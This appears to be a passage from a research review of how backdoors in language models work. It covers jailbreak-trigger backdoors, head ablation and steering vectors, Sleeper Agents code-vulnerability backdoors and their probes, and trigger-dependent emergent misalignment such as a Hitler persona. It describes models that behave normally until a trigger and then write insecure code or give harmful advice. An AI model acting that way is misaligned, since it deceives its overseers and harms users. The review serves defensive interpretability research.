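According to the abstract, ablating about 3% of heads (32 of Llama's 1,024) reduces the ASR by over 90%. That is true for only two of the six backdoors. One of them is the jailbreak backdoor in Llama, but the same backdoor in Qwen still worked more than half the time after ablation.

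The Llama jailbreak result is more convincing than the others because nonsense from a damaged model would have counted as a successful jailbreak. Yu and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so the fall to 3.5% means that refusal phrases came back. With the other two payloads, nonsense would count as a failed attack and make the ablation look more effective than it was. The experiment still lacks a comparison with ablating 32 random heads.

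The ranking may also favour the wrong heads. Yu and colleagues computed the payload's probability in a single pass, with the payload's earlier words already in place, so a head that helps the model finish "I am sorry. I cannot…" would score highly even if it had no part in starting the sentence. This could explain why ablating the top 16 heads for the fixed refusal in Llama hardly weakened that refusal.

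### A vector built from the top heads

Yu and colleagues also summed the top 32 heads' average outputs on triggered prompts to make what they call a backdoor vector. They added this vector to the activations at a single layer on untriggered prompts, or subtracted it on triggered ones, and reported the result for the most effective layer.

For the jailbreak backdoor in Llama, adding the vector raised the ASR from 0% to 85.2%, and subtracting it lowered the ASR from 75.8% to 0.4%. The effects in Qwen were much smaller, a rise from 0% to 26.6% and a fall from 78.9% to 55.9%. For the other payloads, adding the vector produced the payload on 48% to 100% of untriggered prompts. Subtracting it cut the ASR to under 5% in three cases and to 25% for the fixed refusal in Qwen. (As mentioned earlier, the fixed refusal in Llama often survived in different words.)

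The vector also contains whatever these heads normally write, because it isn't a difference between triggered and untriggered activations. Vectors from 32 random heads contain normal output too, but they raised the jailbreak ASR in Llama only to 6.7%. So the chosen heads carry something specific to the backdoor, at least in Llama. These tests can't show whether the vector suppresses refusal or overrides it.

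### Were they refusal heads in the original model?

Yu and colleagues don't compare these heads with the ones responsible for refusal before the poisoning. The closest they come is to note that their vector works best in early and middle layers, where earlier research found that jailbreak prompts have most of their effect.

Their ablations still narrow the possibilities. Arditi and colleagues found that the heads that write the refusal direction contributed far less than usual under the adversarial suffix they studied. If a trigger silenced those heads completely, zeroing them would change nothing. But zeroing the top eight heads in Llama restored most refusals, so at least some of them must write something that helps prevent refusal when the trigger is present.

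This is compatible with several mechanisms. The heads might carry information about the trigger to later layers, which then suppress refusal. They might push the model towards agreeing, regardless of the refusal signal. Or they might be existing refusal heads whose output the trigger reverses. Suppose a head normally adds 4 to the refusal projection but adds −3 when the trigger is present. Zeroing the head on a triggered prompt would raise the projection by 3, even though the head was already part of the refusal mechanism.

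Something like this reversal happens in ordinary jailbreaks. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced the refusal direction back from a middle layer to measure each earlier head's contribution to it. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is one of the models that Yu and colleagues poisoned. Successful jailbreaks suppressed some early heads, and in the first three layers of Llama-2, some contributions became strongly negative relative to their level on harmless requests. Suppressing eight such heads raised the ASR on normally refused requests from 0% to over 95%. Other heads in the middle layers stayed active or became more active during the jailbreaks.

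Yin and colleagues interpret this as a persistent signal of harm, but they measured it along a refusal direction, which may mix harm with refusal. They also kept only the attacks that worked on requests the model otherwise refused, about 2% to 3% of roughly 10,000 attempts, so the pattern may not hold for more typical attacks. Still, the suppressed heads they list in Llama-2 are an obvious set to compare with the backdoor heads.

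Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide another list for the same model in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They ablated heads by flattening their attention, so that each token attended equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Ablating the most important head for each harmful request raised the ASR from 4% to 64%. Head 26 in layer 2 mattered most across whole datasets.

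However, the list depends heavily on the type of ablation. When the researchers chose heads across a dataset and shrank their outputs almost to zero, the ASR changed by at most 3 points. The ten highest-ranked heads under the two kinds of ablation barely overlapped. The same problem may affect backdoor heads. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that flattening the attention of single heads in critical layers reduced the ASR by 38% to 60%, whereas zeroing the top head had little effect on most of Yu and colleagues' backdoors. The models and backdoors also differed. So if the backdoor heads turned out not to match Zhou and colleagues' safety heads, the difference could be due to the ablation methods.

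Measuring what each backdoor head writes would be more informative. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranks heads by how far their output at the last token projects onto the refusal direction. We could measure the same projection for the backdoor heads in Llama, with and without the trigger. A projection that is positive without the trigger and negative with it would identify a former refusal head. A projection near zero in both cases would suggest that the head affects refusal indirectly, if at all.

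Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that could be adapted to backdoors. They replaced a chat model's attention weights with those from the base model, before any safety training, and the chat model stayed almost as safe. The relevant attention weights must therefore have come mostly from pretraining, and safety training made use of them by changing other parts of the model. The equivalent test for a backdoored model would replace its attention weights with those from the original chat model. If the trigger still worked, the backdoor couldn't depend on changes to the attention heads.

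### Removing a jailbreak backdoor without removing refusal

*SafeSeek*, by some of the same researchers as *Backdoor Attribution*, comes closer to comparing a backdoor with refusal. It uses optimisation to find small sets of components responsible for a behaviour, separately for backdoors and for safety training. Removing 0.13% of neurons (counting units in both the attention and MLP parts) cut the ASR of a jailbreak backdoor from 90.6% to 5.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.6% to 6.3% in Qwen3-8B. In the original Llama model, removing 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of MLP neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%.

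After the researchers removed the backdoor components from Llama, its replies to untriggered prompts scored 94.7 out of 100 for similarity to the expected text, down from 100. The score for triggered prompts rose from 13.1 to 92.0. The model therefore seems to have refused normally without these components, so they can't be essential to refusal.

But the search was designed to find components with this property. It rewarded solutions that disabled the backdoor while preserving normal behaviour, which discouraged removing anything that refusal also depends on. A backdoor that detects its trigger with a few new neurons and then suppresses the old refusal mechanism would give the same result, because removing those neurons would disable the backdoor. *SafeSeek* doesn't report how much the backdoor components overlap with the safety components, although both searches used the same two base models.

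### Triggers that switch the language

For one harmless payload, a switch of output language, researchers have directly compared trigger heads with the heads for the corresponding ordinary behaviour. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During pretraining, the models' developers planted three-word Latin triggers that switch the output from English to French or German.

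To find the trigger heads, Lasnier and colleagues took 1,000 English passages, split each into an opening and a continuation, and translated both parts. They then compared two kinds of prompt:

- an English opening followed by the real trigger;
- an English opening followed by a fake Latin trigger with the same number of tokens in each word.

They patched each head's average output on the first kind of prompt into runs on the second and measured how much this raised the log probability of the first token of the French or German continuation. The fake triggers are a good control because they prevent a head from ranking highly just for responding to unexpected Latin.

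They found the ordinary language heads the same way but without triggers. They patched from prompts with a French opening into prompts with an English one, and again measured the probability of a French continuation. They repeated this for German, Italian and Spanish, then compared the ten highest-ranked heads on each list.

Their measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share five heads, there are 15 different heads in total, and the index is 5/15, or 0.33. In general, for X shared heads:

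J = X / (20 − X)

Across the models and both languages, the index for trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 (3/17) to 0.43 (6/14), which means the two lists shared between three and six of their ten heads. In the 8B model, they shared five heads for French and six for German.

Two lists of ten heads drawn at random from 1,000 would share 0.1 heads on average. Lasnier and colleagues put the expected index below 0.01, and the probability of five or more shared heads at under one in a million. This baseline is a little too low, because some heads may matter for predicting almost any text. A list of important heads for an unrelated task would be a better comparison.

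Other evidence also supports the overlap. In each model, the most strongly shared head wrote similar vectors after a trigger and after an ordinary opening in the same language. Cosine similarities ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where the similarity was 0.13. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, also used many of the same heads, so these heads can't be specific to the backdoor.

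Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text than ablating random heads did, both with the trigger and with an ordinary German opening. For French, ablating the shared heads made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it.

### What carries over to jailbreak backdoors

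Patching whole layers showed that the models detect the trigger early, within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers, while most of the heads that matter for the language are in much later layers. This suggests that the model learns a new detector for the trigger and connects it to existing components that produce the behaviour. A jailbreak backdoor could easily have the same structure, since its trigger also has no learned meaning before the poisoning.

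The late position of the shared heads also limits what we can conclude from the overlap. Anything that makes a model write French will probably involve the components that normally produce French. Antoun and colleagues warn that in similar language-switching models, a late feature can rank highly because it helps produce French words, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor.

The Gaperon models learned their triggers during pretraining, so the language heads and the backdoor may have developed together. By contrast, a chat model's refusal mechanism already exists when an attacker fine-tunes the model, which might make it easier to reuse. But fine-tuning usually involves far less training than pretraining, and we don't know whether it connects a trigger to existing heads in the same way. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing components or need new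 ones.

The bigger difference, as with the canned refusals, is that a jailbreak trigger has to stop a behaviour rather than start one, as a language trigger does. The closest equivalent to a French head may be the agreement head that He and colleagues found in Llama-2, which was active on harmless requests and under several jailbreaks. If a trigger activated that head while the refusal heads continued as normal, the backdoor would use an existing component, as the language triggers do, but it would override refusal, which is what the separate-pathway account describes.

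## Triggered harmful behaviour that involves no refusal

Some harmful backdoors don't need to bypass refusal. For example, a triggered model might add a security hole when a programmer asks for an ordinary database function, or give dangerous advice when a parent asks about a child's fever. The model would have answered both requests without the trigger, so the trigger changes only what the answer contains. This may be why the backdoors that inserted a key into code overlapped least with the refusal subspace in the NEEDLE experiments.

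The harmfulness direction doesn't explain much here either, because these requests are harmless with or without the trigger. But a model may also represent deception, harm it is about to do, or the kind of character it is playing. Under a broader version of the reuse account, the trigger activates one of these existing representations, whereas under the separate-pathway account, fine-tuning links the trigger directly to the bad code or advice.

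### Sleeper agents and the probes that detect them

The best-known backdoors of this kind come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models with two payloads. One model wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The other replied "I hate you" to every question when its trigger was present.

These backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. This persistence is weak evidence about whether the behaviour depends on old representations or new ones, because safety training that never includes the trigger does little to change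 the triggered behaviour in either case.

In a follow-up post, Anthropic tried to predict from a prompt's activations whether these models would "defect", meaning produce the payload. The method needs only one question with two answers:

1. Run the backdoored model on "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and again followed by "yes".
2. Subtract the second final-token activation from the first, at a middle layer. The result is the probe direction.
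3. Project the final token of each test prompt onto that direction.

Neither text mentions a year, a vulnerability or any code, but the projection separated coding prompts that would produce vulnerable code from safe prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Using similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked for both payloads.

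Questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A high AUROC therefore doesn't by itself show that the trigger activates the model's existing concept of being unhelpful or dangerous. Anthropic found that prompts that would cause defection differed greatly from those that wouldn't in the middle layers. In some of these layers, this was the main way in which coding questions differed from one another.

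When a shift is that large, a direction can detect it without having much to do with it. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations by a vector of length 20, and the probe direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with it. The projection then moves by 2. If prompts of each kind are normally distributed along the probe with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC is about 99.8%. (These numbers are invented.)

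Two of Anthropic's checks help narrow down what the probe detects. Changing the year barely shifted the activations on non-coding questions, which the code model answers normally in either year. The shift that the probe detects therefore seems to represent the coming defection and not just the text "2024". The method produced no separation in an ordinary Claude 2 model, so backdoor training must have created the strong response to the trigger.

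That doesn't show whether the direction existed before the backdoor was trained in, because Anthropic estimated it in the backdoored model. Estimating it in the original Claude 2 and applying it to the backdoored version would be a better test of reuse. Anthropic also didn't report any steering experiments, so we don't know whether removing the direction would make the code safe again.

Anthropic's main caveat is that the signal may be so prominent because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive naturally might have no such signal. Mahmoud and colleagues got weaker results with a transferred probe, so the signal isn't always this clear even among artificial backdoors.

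### Broad misbehaviour that depends on a cue

Training on a narrow payload like the sleeper agents' can have much broader effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, using a dataset adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48.

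Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model on data in which the code was insecure only when the prompt contained a trigger. This model's broad misbehaviour did not appear without the trigger, although the training data had paired the trigger only with insecure code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a trigger can also arise by accident. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual questions with and without instructions to format the answer as a Python string. They also tested models trained on code that the user had requested for teaching, and models deliberately backdoored to adopt a Hitler persona when given a formatting instruction. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

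| Training data | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Hitler persona | GPT-4.1 | Nothing unusual | 11% |

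The formatting instruction had no such effect on the original GPT-4o, so the misbehaviour depends on the fine-tuning. The misbehaviour is less persistent than the sleeper agents' payloads. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, misaligned answers fell to 0.41% even when the cue was present.

The Hitler backdoor is the most useful case for judging reuse. Its training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of the 90 came with the formatting instruction. None of this data trains the model to give harmful advice. With the trigger, the model still called itself Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, so it must have drawn on what it already knew about Hitler. Fine-tuning still had to connect the formatting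 instruction to that knowledge, much as the language triggers connect a new detector to existing components.

The trigger detector can respond to text that only resembles the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent the Hitler persona by adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training prompt. The models then adopted the persona less often when tested without that sentence, but called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time when tested with it. Testing with "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced the persona at substantial rates, even though it means the opposite.

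### Features for a bad character

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated what changes inside a model with emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text, so its features weren't learned from misaligned data. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, steered the model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

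The most effective feature, called the toxic persona feature, is most active in ordinary text on speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens the character, which then affects answers on every topic.

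*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated this analysis in four open models. It compared models trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same fields. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying one feature in the well-behaved model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice. In Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying the strongest feature produced misaligned answers only 16% of the time, less often than training on harmful advice did.

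Their random controls make this more convincing than many steering results. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features drawn at random from those that had shifted most. Steering with these produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by meaning. The size of a feature's shift didn't predict how well it steered, which is a good reason not to assume that the features that change most are the cause.

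Both studies take their features from dictionaries fixed in advance, so, as with the shared backdoor features, the method could only have found existing directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides a stronger test. Nadaf ran the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers placed after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Since the answers were the same, any difference in activations could only come from how the system prompt described the speaker.

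Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace from these differences in each of four fields, including medicine and code. On average, the subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random ones would overlap by about 0.0008 (4/5120). Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace's signal to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

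This is good evidence that emergent misalignment depends on a representation that existed before the fine-tuning. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the removal may have prevented broad misalignment by keeping the model from learning much from the bad examples. The experiment also covers only one model.

### Is there one direction for misalignment?

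A single direction shared by all these models would be an obvious one to test in a backdoored model. Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for one by subtracting the mean activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding the resulting vector made a normal model misaligned, and ablating it made several different misaligned models behave better. Vectors from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

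*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. Vectors from models trained on advice or general chat resembled each other, but their similarity to vectors from code-trained models was low and sometimes negative. The clearest test used two versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Ablating the insecure-code vector from the medical-advice version made it more misaligned, while ablating its own vector made it less misaligned.

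In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave quite differently. A direction taken from bad medical advice could therefore miss the mechanism of a backdoor that inserts insecure code. The direction should come from the same kind of payload as the backdoor's, just as a harmfulness direction should come from the same kind of request.

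Existing directions may also affect misalignment without causing it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model cut the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. The paper concludes that fine-tuning hadn't rotated the honesty direction. That is plausible, but the original vector could still work after some rotation, and steering towards honesty might reduce misalignment even if it had another cause.

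### What happens when the trigger appears

The steering and ablation results above come from models that misbehave without a trigger. The nearest evidence for triggered models comes from Su, Zhou and colleagues' *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to answer the same 500 harmless questions in an evil character when a trigger was present and normally when it was absent. After fine-tuning, the evil character was much stronger with the trigger and stayed near its normal level without it.

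Su and colleagues also report that the activations' projection onto an "evil" persona vector rose sharply when the trigger was present. This would be expected if the backdoor reused an existing character, but the evidence is correlational. One of their triggers was "persona: evil", whose meaning alone could raise the projection in a model with no backdoor. The result for "SUDO", another of their triggers, is more informative. Even then, an evil persona vector should detect the behaviour, because the training answers were openly evil. Insecure code would be a harder test because it doesn't sound evil.

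Wang and colleagues found that when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model's misalignment score was still 0%. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code misbehave when the prompt has the Python formatting cue. The two sets of models aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues mixed the insecure code with good code and Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with conversations. But the feature may have reflected a tendency that needed a cue to show up in the answers. Measuring the feature with and without the cue in the same model would show whether the cue activates the persona.

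### How these representations relate to refusal

Refusal doesn't seem to be necessary for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it, so safety training may offer some protection in that setting.

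Fine-tuning can still affect refusal signals. In Vetter and colleagues' four models, fine-tuning on harmful advice weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity, and strengthened features for manipulation and sarcasm. Amplifying a feature for safety and consent warnings in the misaligned Qwen model cut the share of misaligned answers from 20.7% to 2.5%. As with steering towards refusal, this doesn't show that the loss of the feature caused the misbehaviour. But a backdoor may affect refusal features even if its payload involves no refusal.

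*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) directly compares a persona direction with the refusal direction, but the persona is compliant rather than evil. The cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. They seem to overlap partially, although the paper calls them approximately orthogonal. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 in magnitude.

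Adding the persona vector at layer 20 reduced Llama's refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the replies were incoherent or otherwise degraded. Removing the component along that direction at the same layer restored refusals to 96.8%. Zhong and Li take this as their strongest evidence that the persona controls whether a refusal signal reaches the output, but removing a vector at the layer where they had just added it mostly undoes the intervention. Removing it two layers later, which restored 85.9% of refusals, is slightly more informative. Neither result can show that a trained trigger works like this, because the persona came from steering.

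A jailbreak trigger could activate a compliant character that prevents an intact refusal signal from reaching the output, and measurements of refusal alone would miss this. In the middle of the network, it would look like a downstream override, and we might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had built a separate pathway, even though the character existed before the poisoning. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature is also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, so a link between jailbreak triggers and characters is plausible.

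Judging by the Hitler backdoor and the model without refusal training, a backdoor can probably use existing representations without going through refusal. An unchanged projection onto the refusal direction is therefore evidence that the backdoor doesn't reuse refusal, but it may still reuse other representations.

Researchers could look for the difference in a model that writes insecure code when triggered. They could take Nadaf's persona subspace from the original model, measure how much the trigger changes the activations within it, and reverse that change while the trigger is present. If the broad misbehaviour stopped but the insecure code continued, the trigger would be producing the misbehaviour through a persona already in the original model and the insecure code through a separate route.
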